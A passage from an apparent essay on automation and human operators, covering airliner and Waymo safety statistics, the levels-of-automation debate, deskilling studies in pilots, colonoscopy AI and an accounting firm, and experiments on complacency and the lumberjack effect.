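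The fairest comparison is between generations 3 and 4 over the last ten years, because both were flying in that period. Generation 4 aircraft had about a third as many fatal accidents per flight, but automation does not explain the whole difference. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft. One collided with an army helicopter, one lost an engine from its wing during take-off, and one veered off the runway and hit a vehicle. Better cockpit software would not have prevented the engine from detaching. Two of the three aircraft were more than 30 years old.

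The classification also obscures a failure of automation. Airbus puts the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3, but its two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019, came after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Counting those crashes under generation 4 would not eliminate the difference between the two generations' fatal accident rates, because the generation 3 rate amounts to roughly 20 fatal accidents in ten years.

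Accident rates by type are better evidence for automation. Crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground were 87% less common in generation 3, which introduced terrain warnings and navigation displays, than in generation 2. Crashes after a loss of control in flight were 91% less common in generation 4, which introduced envelope protection, than in generation 3. These averages cover each generation's whole history, so part of the difference comes from better training and regulation over time. But the largest reductions were in the accidents the new equipment was meant to prevent.

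Trained pilots stayed at the controls in all these aircraft, and a terrain warning is useful only if they respond by climbing. The airline record therefore supports automation that works alongside skilled people, but it doesn't show how safely an airliner would fly without them. It also doesn't show whether pilots have become worse at recovering from rare failures, because accident rates measure only the harm that still occurs.

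### Cars with nobody to take over

Driverless taxis provide evidence about automation without a person at the controls. In September 2026 Waymo announced results for the 271 million miles its taxis had driven by the end of June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

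Waymo also breaks down the injury crashes by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, perhaps because a careful car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Waymo's earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles found reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 96% at intersections, so the results have hardly changed with almost five times the distance.

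Waymo charts its confidence intervals but doesn't give the numbers, so we can only approximate them. Its rates imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, which gives a 95% interval for the reduction of roughly 79% to 85%. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the numbers are about 3 and 58, and the interval is roughly 85% to 99%. These intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes and assume that the human rate is correct.

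Waymo did this study itself, using crash reports that it has to file with the US road safety regulator. It publishes the data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Insurance claims provide a partial check. According to *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims over 25 million miles. Waymo describes its research with Swiss Re as a collaboration, so this check is not fully independent.

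The human crash rate is the hardest part to get right. Many people never report minor crashes to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from the records and corrects for it. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so Waymo's advantage over a sober driver in a new car would be smaller. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, left freeways out of the human figures, and has no results for snow.

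The estimated reduction also varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rates in the two cities are similar, but its estimate of the human rate is almost three times as high in San Francisco, so the percentage depends heavily on the benchmark. Even in Los Angeles, though, the advantage would disappear only if human drivers caused injuries about a third as often as Waymo estimates, and an error that large seems unlikely.

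### The argument for removing the handover

Some advocates of automation agree with Bainbridge that the operator's hardest job is to take over from the machine after a long period of watching it. They conclude from results like these that designers should abolish that job. If nobody has to notice a failure, understand it and act in time, it doesn't matter that people have become slow at doing so. A driverless car that can't continue, for example, should stop at the roadside by itself instead of waking a passenger to take the wheel.

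Waymo's figures show that a machine can do one demanding job without handing control to a human and still cause much less harm than people do. They do not show how much harm the handover causes, because they compare driverless cars with ordinary human driving, not the same software with and without a human supervisor.

Crash statistics reveal much less about rare conditions that affect a whole city than about routine driving. The 271 million miles driven include an enormous number of left turns but very few citywide power cuts. The usual statistics also treat each crash as a separate event, but the cars all run similar software and may react to a power cut in the same way, so each power cut is a single trial however many cars are on the road. Crash counts would also miss much of the harm. When a power cut in San Francisco stalled many of Waymo's cars, a car blocking an intersection did not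 count as a crash unless something hit it.

Most of all, the argument depends on the system being able to stop safely. A car can usually pull over, and a train can often wait between stations. But an aircraft in flight has to keep flying, and a power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, and shutting it down would itself cause a blackout.

Shutting down part of a grid may endanger the rest. In 2003, relays shut off the heavily loaded Sammis-Star line, and its load moved to other lines that could not carry it. A grid's closest equivalent to a car pulling over safely is a small, deliberate blackout, which FirstEnergy's operators never attempted.

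Automatic schemes like those some utilities had in 2003 can make such a cut, so engineers can remove the handover for emergencies they have defined in advance. Other emergencies require either a machine or a person able to handle situations nobody planned for. The record of driverless taxis doesn't help much in choosing between the two, because a taxi can usually stop when it meets something it can't handle.

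### Whether the amount of automation matters

Jamieson and Skraaning think the argument about more or less automation is badly framed. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they argue that ranking systems by how much they automate does little to predict how people perform in real control rooms. They base this view partly on twenty years of experiments with operators in realistic simulators of industrial processes.

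Such rankings derive from the ten-step scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not, and never meant the scale to guide designers. Later researchers used levels of automation to predict performance. They expected operators to be less aware of the situation as automation increased, a pattern called the lumberjack effect. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found broad support for it.

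Jamieson and Skraaning found that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They considered these four together with their own experiment on licensed nuclear plant operators. In routine work, more automation went with better performance among airline pilots and worse performance among the military personnel. The other three experiments showed no consistent relation. Four of the five also measured situation awareness. Three found no relation with the level of automation, and in the nuclear experiment awareness improved as automation increased, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

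This is good evidence against applying results from students directly to a control room, but weaker evidence that the level of automation has no effect there. The pooling method counted two conditions as equal unless the difference between them was statistically significant, so a "no relation" result may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect one. Only one of the five experiments, with air traffic controllers, reported how well people worked after losing the automation. It also found no relation with the level of automation, but one experiment can't settle whether more automation makes failures worse.

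Jamieson and Skraaning also report that practitioners have tried using levels of automation and given them up. Several airlines wrote policies that told pilots which level to use, but later dropped the levels because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that can't be ranked on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker who had reviewed two such scales asked whether anyone in the room found the concept useful, and nobody said yes.

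### Kaber's defence of levels

Jamieson and Skraaning were answering David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop one of the scales. His paper opened a journal's special issue on whether research methods were keeping up with automation, as EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes. Kaber accepted that the experiments gave inconsistent results and that researchers needed to study real working conditions. He still wanted to keep levels of automation, and warned against discarding what was useful in them along with the flaws.

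Kaber argued that designers have to decide now what a machine should do, and that levels of automation are a convenient way to set out the options. He considered them the best tool researchers can offer, and thought it would be rash to discard them before someone has a replacement. As evidence that they are useful, he noted that SAE, the car industry's engineering society, had adopted levels for automated driving. He thought more detail would remedy poor predictions. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) calls for studies of how people actually respond at different levels, so that researchers can build more detailed frameworks from them. This hope is reasonable, because we would expect experiments on one level to disagree if that level covers two quite different designs.

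Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a tool that predicts badly is not handy, especially for designing safety-critical equipment. They wrote that the idea was already about 65 years old and that more data had not fixed its problems. They expected that adding detail would eventually produce a separate description of every system and no general predictions for designers to use. They criticized the SAE levels for leaving out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, which both affect how a car moves. They also rejected the demand for a replacement, because a theory can be wrong even if no one has a better one.

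They are right about that last point, but designers still have to make decisions in the meantime. They suggest building prototypes, testing them with real operators and drawing principles from the results. This is slow and expensive, and it gives regulators no quick way to compare two plants. But it raises questions that levels of automation leave out, such as whether operators should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that represents them all, and whether the whole crew should see the information it gives to one member.

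Neither side's evidence directly addresses dependence. FirstEnergy's alarm program would rank low on any scale of automation, yet the operators could hardly do without it. If the level of automation is a poor predictor of danger, a regulator can't use it to judge how dangerous a control room is, and would still need to ask what happens there when the automation fails.

### Failures of the display

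One answer is that it depends on what the operators can see. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that designers should concentrate on how the interface shows pilots what the automation is doing. This applies both when the automation breaks and when it works as designed but still contributes to an accident. He thinks the crew should be able to see:

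- what state the automation is in and what it is trying to achieve
- what limits it has and whether it is getting close to one
- whether its data are valid and its behaviour is reasonable in the wider situation
- how to intervene

For Bainbridge's worry about controllers that hide faults, this would mean displaying how much the controller is compensating. The operator of the leaking tank would see the pump's power rise day by day and would not be surprised when it reached its maximum. This would make the pump less dangerous without reducing the automation.

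FirstEnergy's operators needed something similar, but the obvious display, a status light based on the IT staff's diagnostics, would have shown that their alarms were working, because those diagnostics missed the frozen program. A better design would have sent a test alarm through the whole system every minute and warned the operators if it did not reach their screens. But the designer would have had to anticipate that the alarm program could be running and doing nothing.

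Good displays therefore depend on engineers knowing what can go wrong and where the machine's limits lie. They usually know this for a pump. For a learned system they may not, and then nobody can draw the limit on a screen. Those who think that design decides the outcome have to show that companies can find such limits, display them and keep people able to act on them. Those who fear dependence have to show that good design can't do enough. Their disagreement comes down to six questions:

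1. Do operators lose the skills they need without the machine, or can practice preserve them?
2. Do people notice and correct the machine's errors?
3. Can testing reveal when a learned system will fail, even in rare conditions?
4. Does understanding the system's reasoning help operators control it?
5. Do AI failures spread further than other failures?
6. Can a company keep a manual fallback that works when it is needed?

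## Do operators lose the skills they need without the machine?

Bainbridge predicted that people who supervise a machine would gradually lose both the hand skills and the knowledge needed to do its job. Experiments suggest, however, that hand skills last much longer. A plant controller uses hand skill to bring a process to a new level without overshooting, and diagnostic and planning skill to work out that a gauge is wrong or decide what to do next. Deskilling is the loss of either kind of skill through lack of practice. A controller who joined after the machine took over may instead never have learned to run the plant without it.

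The most direct measurements of skill loss come from pilots and doctors, and the most detailed case comes from an accounting firm. None of this evidence comes from a control room, so any conclusion about infrastructure is an inference.

### What pilots forget

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying and tested them four months later. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing where the aircraft was, calculating in their heads and recognising abnormal situations. Flying rules later reflected this difference. They allowed a pilot without passengers to fly by sight after almost two years without flying, but not to fly on instruments after a gap of more than six months.

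Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how this affects their skills. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, with an average of almost 18,000 flight hours, and put them in a 747 simulator at a NASA research centre. A second pilot, who was working with the experimenters, sat beside each of them and carried out instructions but offered no advice.

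The experimenters tested the pilots' hand-flying skills by having them follow a programmed route in three ways. In one, the autopilot flew. In another, the pilots steered by hand while a display showed them which control movements to make and an automatic throttle managed the engines. In the last, they flew by hand from the basic instruments.

The pilots did reasonably well. While arriving at the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases with the autopilot and in 5 of 48 in each of the manual modes. The difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment with 16 pilots could easily have missed a modest loss of skill. They had more trouble abandoning a landing and climbing away, which happens fast. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one manual mode and 2 of 32 in the other. Still, only two of the 16 said they ever practised with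 all the aids off, so their hand-flying skills had lasted well with very little practice.

The pilots did worse at the mental work of flying than at controlling the plane by hand. The experimenters took away the flight management computer, which navigates along a programmed route, and asked the pilots to navigate with radio beacons. All 16 had trained thoroughly in this method, but none still practised it. Nearly all could tune in a beacon, but they missed an assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. Altitude errors in the earlier hand-flying test had averaged less than 1,000 feet. An error of thousands of feet seems more likely to come from forgetting a step than from imprecise control of the plane.

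The experimenters also secretly disabled the warnings that tell pilots when an instrument has failed, which put the pilots in much the same position as FirstEnergy's operators. They introduced three faults, one of which made every airspeed display wrong in the same way. Casner and colleagues found that the pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with navigating and recognising faults than with handling the aircraft.

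About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was on, compared with 7% when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. This suggests that supervising the automation closely may preserve those skills, but it's also possible that weaker pilots pay less attention.

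The study had no earlier results for the same pilots, so it can't show how much of their trouble was due to forgetting. But the pattern matches the 1971 results, where the pilots had been proficient only four months before. Both studies suggest that Bainbridge was too pessimistic about the loss of manual skills but right about the loss of knowledge. A grid dispatcher's job involves very little manual skill and depends almost entirely on the kind of knowledge that fades, so power companies can take little reassurance from these results.

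### Colonoscopies with and without AI

Colonoscopy allows a more direct test of deskilling by AI, because doctors can switch the AI off and do the same job without it. The doctor moves a camera through the patient's bowel to look for polyps, small growths on the bowel lining, and the AI draws a box around anything suspicious on the live picture. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers.

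Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors in Poland did without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but the experienced ones did not. After the AI was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its performance before the AI was introduced.

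| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| What they had to find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When researchers measured unassisted skill afterwards | While the doctors still used AI on other patients | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| Experienced doctors, before and after | 28.4% → 22.4% | 28.3% → 27.2% |
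| Less experienced doctors, before and after | Not studied | 31.9% → 36.3% |

The rise among the less experienced Norwegians seems to come from a change in their patients. In the last phase, their patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, a condition in which doctors find fewer polyps. After adjusting for such differences, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change.

They think their result may differ from the Polish one because of timing. The Polish doctors were alternating between working with and without AI, so they may still have been relying on the AI's on-screen box when the AI was off. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when the AI is on. If that habit carries over to examinations without AI, it could wear off once the AI is permanently removed.

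The experienced Norwegians may also have relied on the AI very little, which would make them unlikely to lose skill because of it. They found slightly fewer polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. The doctors also didn't use it for very long. Most of the 13 did only about 100 examinations with AI, though a few did 200 or 300.

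The Norwegian trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would have missed a loss of skill at finding them. It also relied on the doctors' own estimates of size. The Polish study was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could look like a loss of skill. For example, if doctors used the AI only for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among everyone else would fall even if the doctors were just as skilled. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that studies like this do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

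The two results may not conflict. If about half of the Polish examinations came before the AI was introduced, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from roughly 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. The experienced Norwegians' rate fell by about 1 point, with an interval from a 5-point fall to a 3-point rise. A true fall of 3 points would fit both studies. Both intervals treat every examination as independent, although each doctor did many, so the real uncertainty is larger.

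Doctors also varied widely around the Norwegian average. Three of the six experienced doctors did worse after using AI and three did better. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, but we would expect some swings like that by chance. Among the less experienced doctors, three did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, far too few to judge them individually.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Pedersen's team points out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss. So it is plausible that doctors get somewhat worse at working without AI while they use it regularly, but nobody has shown that the loss lasts.

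Even a real loss would not necessarily make patients worse off. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a clinic gained those 14.4 points whenever the AI was on and lost the 6 points seen in Poland whenever it was off, the AI would have to be off for about 70% of examinations before the clinic found fewer adenomas overall than before it used AI. But if doctors gain nothing from the AI, as seems true of the experienced Norwegians, any loss of skill makes patients worse off.

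### Learning the job with the machine on

Trainees who start with the machine may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors and pilots once had. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, warns that AI helps senior engineers work faster but can harm younger workers, who learn by collaborating with experts. In a control room, for instance, a senior dispatcher might once have asked a junior colleague to work out whether a line could safely be taken out of service. If he asks the AI instead, he gets a quick answer, but the junior colleague doesn't learn how to work it out.

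The same article describes a 2025 survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. Office workers said AI made their tasks feel easier. The researchers found that these workers were leaving the problem-solving to the AI and concentrating on gathering and combining its answers. We would expect people to miss out on a skill by working this way, but a survey of what workers say about their work can't show that they did.

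One study of trainees suggests the opposite. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of six young doctors in Poland. Three had learned colonoscopy with AI and three without it, and all had to do at least 500 supervised examinations to finish training. The researchers compared the first 1,000 examinations each doctor then did alone and without AI. The doctors who had trained with AI found an adenoma in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They were also better at finding sessile lesions, which are flatter and easier to miss.

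Orzeszko and colleagues think the AI's frequent alerts taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more carefully. The trainees did spend about a minute longer on each inspection, though inspection times were missing for 38% of patients.

This is weak evidence, because 6,000 patients can't make up for having only six doctors. Nobody assigned the doctors to their training at random, and detection rates vary widely between doctors. Before using any AI, the seven less experienced Norwegians had rates from 22% to 46%. Some of that variation reflects differences between their patients, but two groups of three doctors could easily differ by 5 points without any effect from AI. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed the other three, that would happen by chance one time in 20.

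Still, the result makes sense, because the trainees moved the camera and searched every picture themselves, and the AI pointed out things they might have missed. A trainee who overlooks a polyp and then sees a box appear around it gets immediate feedback on his own attempt. He would have no attempt to correct if he only received a finished answer.

The less experienced Norwegians also searched for themselves, but they neither gained nor lost much. They had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial and used the AI for only about 100 more, while the Polish trainees had the AI from the beginning. That could explain the difference, but so could the small number of doctors in both studies.

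### An accounting firm that forgot what its software did

All of these people knew what their job was, but the staff at one accounting firm in northern Europe lost track even of that. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs what happened from 25 interviews. The researchers went to the firm to ask about automation in general and found by accident that experienced accountants could no longer do part of their work.

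The work concerned fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which a company owns for years. Accountants write off part of the assets' value each year. In this country, the company's accounts and its tax return can treat these write-offs differently, so someone has to track the difference. The rules are complicated, give little practical guidance and change often.

In 2008 the firm bought software that did almost all of this. The accountants entered what each asset had cost and how to write it off, and the software produced a completed tax form. It also suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask. One accountant recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". The accountants remained legally responsible for the reports, but they largely stopped checking them.

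The firm took some precautions. The software could explain its calculations, and one accountant attended outside courses and passed the material on to the others. But the others rarely opened the explanations, and one of them often stopped listening during the training because the software would handle any new rules anyway.

In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system so that everyone would use the same one. They didn't realise how much the accountants depended on the old software, and the accountants didn't fully know either. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the case, describes how the accountants tried to list the features they needed in the new system and couldn't name them all. One function in the old software allocated the differences between the two sets of write-offs.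 The firm left it out because it sounded like a luxury, and no one realised that they would now have to allocate the differences by hand.

Nothing seemed wrong for some months. Then the tax office and clients began asking why the figures on balance sheets did not match. The accountant who had attended the courses had left soon after the firm decided to drop the software, and the firm had to bring in consultants from the software's maker.

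The accountants' skills recovered slowly. They studied tax law, took compulsory courses, wrote manuals and worked backwards from old reports to find out how the software had calculated its figures. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the switch. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) cites the case to argue that an organisation's abilities do not return by themselves when it withdraws an AI system.

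One accountant, who had been at the firm for 15 years, had forgotten how to do the work by hand. Another had never done it by hand and had to learn. Neither problem was visible while the software was running, because both accountants produced correct reports.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe skill loss as a vicious circle. When software works well, people have less reason to check it, so they understand less of the work, which makes them rely on the software even more. Managers see good results and no errors, so they don't insist on training. This can continue for years until someone takes the software away.

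Only four of the interviewees had experienced the loss themselves, and they described it from memory. Nobody tested their skills before or after. But their accounts agreed, and the balance sheets did contain errors. The case also suggests that deskilling does not require modern AI, since the software seems to have applied tax rules that its makers had programmed.

### From clinics to control rooms

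The medical studies probably apply best to AI that helps people watch for something. A doctor who uses AI during a colonoscopy still steers the camera and looks at every picture. A dispatcher who keeps watching the grid while a program flags unusual readings is in a similar position, and the colonoscopy results suggest that he might lose little or no skill. But if the program also diagnoses the problem and chooses the response, he stops practising the skills that faded in the pilots and accountants, and the colonoscopy results would then be too optimistic.

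They may also underestimate how badly operators would do in the first hour without AI. The Norwegian researchers averaged each doctor's results over the whole last phase, typically about 100 examinations or more, so a bad first week followed by a recovery would hardly show. Dispatchers in an emergency have much less time to recover. In Ohio they had about an hour. The Polish study measured doctors while they were still used to having AI, which is closer to a control room suddenly losing it.

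We also can't apply the clinic's 70% break-even point to a grid, because it is based on the assumption that working without the AI does about the same harm on any day. On a grid, a storm or cyberattack could disable the AI and damage the network at the same time, so operators might have to work without it on the days when mistakes do the most harm. A utility could have its AI running 99.9% of the time and still suffer badly from deskilling in the remaining nine hours a year.

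There are also reasons to worry less. Dispatchers seldom faced a spreading blackout even before AI, so automation can't take away much practice at stopping one. AI is more likely to erode the everyday familiarity with a grid that helps operators notice when something looks odd. Control rooms also have several operators, and one may remember what another has forgotten, whereas the pilots in the simulator had no such help. But colleagues are less useful if they all stopped practising at the same time, as they did at the accounting firm.

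The harm from lost skills also depends on how much time people have to relearn them. If AI takes over planning work, an engineer who has forgotten how to study a new connection can look it up, though the customer waits longer. The accountants recovered in much the same way, at considerable cost, but a dispatcher with a failing line has no time to relearn the job.

These considerations conflict, and more colonoscopy studies can't resolve them. A utility could test its own dispatchers on a simulator without the AI, once before installing the system and regularly afterwards. It is most likely to skip the first test, because the dispatchers still do the work every day at that point and nobody doubts their ability. Without that test, the utility could see which tasks its dispatchers found difficult but not how much better they had once been, as happened when Casner and colleagues tested pilots.

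## Do people notice and correct the machine's errors?

A dispatcher who has kept all his skills can still let a failure spread, because he can't use them until he realises the machine is wrong. FirstEnergy's operators were in this position until they realised their alarms had stopped.

### From noticing to acting

To recover from a failure, an operator has to notice it, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. Working automation can speed up every step. An alarm alerts the operator to an overload sooner than they would find it themselves, and a program can list the power stations that could relieve it. When the automation is wrong or has stopped, the same steps can take longer than they did before it was installed.

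People are less likely to notice a machine's errors because they look less at a process it is handling. The psychologist Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, mentions a China Airlines jumbo jet that lost power in one engine in 1985. The autopilot kept the wings level by steering increasingly hard against the uneven thrust, and the crew did not notice how close the autopilot was to its limit. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control. In 1983, Bainbridge had warned about automatic controllers that hide a fault by compensating for it.

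People are worse at diagnosing problems when a machine does the work, because they remember what they do better than what they watch. A dispatcher who watched a program open three breakers this morning may have to look up how his grid is connected, which he would know if he had opened them himself. Wickens adds that many automated systems don't show what they are doing or why.

When the machine recommends a bad response, operators need time and some confidence to reject it before looking for a better one. Whether they can then act depends on how well they have kept in practice and whether they still have manual controls.

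### Complacency and automation bias

In this field, complacency means that someone stops watching closely because he assumes without good reason that all is well. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) takes a similar definition from a US reporting system for aviation incidents. Automation bias is broader, because it also includes following a machine that is wrong. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, and errors of commission, where he acts on a wrong prompt. FirstEnergy's operators made an error of omission. A dispatcher who disconnects a healthy line because a program wrongly reports a fault makes an error of commission.

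The best-known experiment on complacency is reported in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Volunteers who were not pilots worked on a simple flight simulation. They kept a marker on a target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system missed some faults, and the volunteers had to catch those.

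For some volunteers, the system corrected a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Volunteers caught 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, volunteers caught the faults very efficiently with either system.

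This suggests that complacency has more to do with divided attention than with laziness. People doing three tasks at once neglect the one that seems to need the least attention. This is often sensible, and it would be hard to train people out of a habit that works well nearly every day.

The volunteers saw their automation miss at least one fault in eight, whereas a control-room system may go years without a serious error. Wickens says people respond worst to the first failure because they don't expect it. The 33% figure could therefore be too optimistic for a dispatcher who has never seen the system fail, or too pessimistic because dispatchers are trained, work in teams and usually have other sources of information.

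Experienced operators have this problem too. Gawron describes an experiment in which pilots could do a simple sorting task themselves or leave it to an automated system. A third of them kept using the system throughout a period when it was failing. She also describes a study of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992 in which people had lost track of the situation. The most common type of error was failure to monitor, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task, which fits the 1993 result. But incident reports don't show how often pilots were distracted and caught the problem anyway.

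### The lumberjack effect

If people pay less attention to a machine that does more, we would expect its failures to do more harm. Wickens and his colleagues named this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. They attribute people's worse performance after a failure to a loss of situation awareness.

Wickens gives the example of an experiment with a simulated robot arm of the kind astronauts use. Volunteers either steered it by hand, followed a line on the screen that showed the right path, or let an autopilot follow the line. The automation worked perfectly for six trials, and the arm moved faster and more accurately with more automation. On the seventh, the experimenters gave the system the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and they disabled the warning that the arm was close to an obstacle. The failure harmed performance most when volunteers were using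 the autopilot. It did very little harm when they were following the line themselves, although the line had also improved on manual steering in the routine trials.

The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues pooled experiments that varied the degree of automation and measured routine performance, along with situation awareness, performance after a failure, or both. On average, more automation went with better routine performance, lower workload, less situation awareness and worse performance after a failure. Wickens calls the effect on situation awareness weak, though statistically significant, and accepts that a correlation doesn't prove that lost awareness causes worse performance after a failure.

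The robot-arm result also suggests that the type of automation matters. People still steer when a system shows them where to go, but they only watch when it steers for them.

### A test with nuclear crews

Most of the evidence had come from students, so in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the predictions on professionals. In their experiment, eight licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant and its control room.

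The crews tested the plant's pressure relief valves using a computerised procedure system. Every crew worked with four versions of the system. In one they carried out the steps manually, and in the other three the system did progressively more. In each run, one relief valve stuck open, and the crew could deal with it by closing a second valve coupled to it. The same valve caused trouble twice more in that run, once after a disturbance such as a steam leak and once after the reactor shut down automatically. Each time, the crew had to close the second valve quickly to stop the plant from losing coolant.

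According to the lumberjack model, crews with more automation should have handled the valve worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found no such effect, and no effect on workload. Their measure of situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. They concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They welcomed an experiment with real operators but did not accept that it had tested their model. Their main objection was that the plant had failed, not the procedure system. A system that helps crews deal with faults might well improve their performance as long as it keeps working. They wrote that in a proper test, the procedure system itself would have become unavailable or made a mistake, such as suggesting a wrong step.

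The two kinds of failure were not completely separate. The procedure system could not go on to its next step while the valve was stuck, so the crews lost some of its help just when they had a problem to solve.

Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off between a gain in normal work and a loss after a failure, so the experiment could test only the loss.

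They suspected that eight crews were too few. Comparing two versions of the system across eight crews gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences. That would mean about seven of the eight crews doing worse with more automation. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed and still matter in a nuclear plant.

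The measure of situation awareness was even weaker. After each run, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open, which he needs to know to respond in time. Automation may have helped crews understand which readings mattered, but the result doesn't show that they followed events better.

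Finally, the operators rated themselves as further out of the loop as automation increased. This trend was statistically reliable and supported the lumberjack model. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed this evidence too readily.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). To answer the objection about sample size, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no effect on response time or task performance. They put the new analysis's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of an assumed size, at 94%. They also complained of a double standard over situation awareness, because the 2014 meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures. On the operators' ratings, they later argued that crews might have disliked the automation simply because it was new to them.

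The larger dataset makes it less likely that more automation greatly harmed how these crews handled a stuck valve. It doesn't address the objection that a stuck valve was the wrong failure to test.

### What counts as a failure of automation

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Jamieson and Skraaning argued that researchers had never agreed on what an automation failure was, and that some definitions were too narrow and others too broad. They proposed three classes of failure, with a separate category for human and organisational slips.

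The crash of Air France flight 447 shows how much the answer depends on what counts as a machine error. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers received inconsistent readings, so the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. The flight controls also switched to a mode without protection against stalling. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

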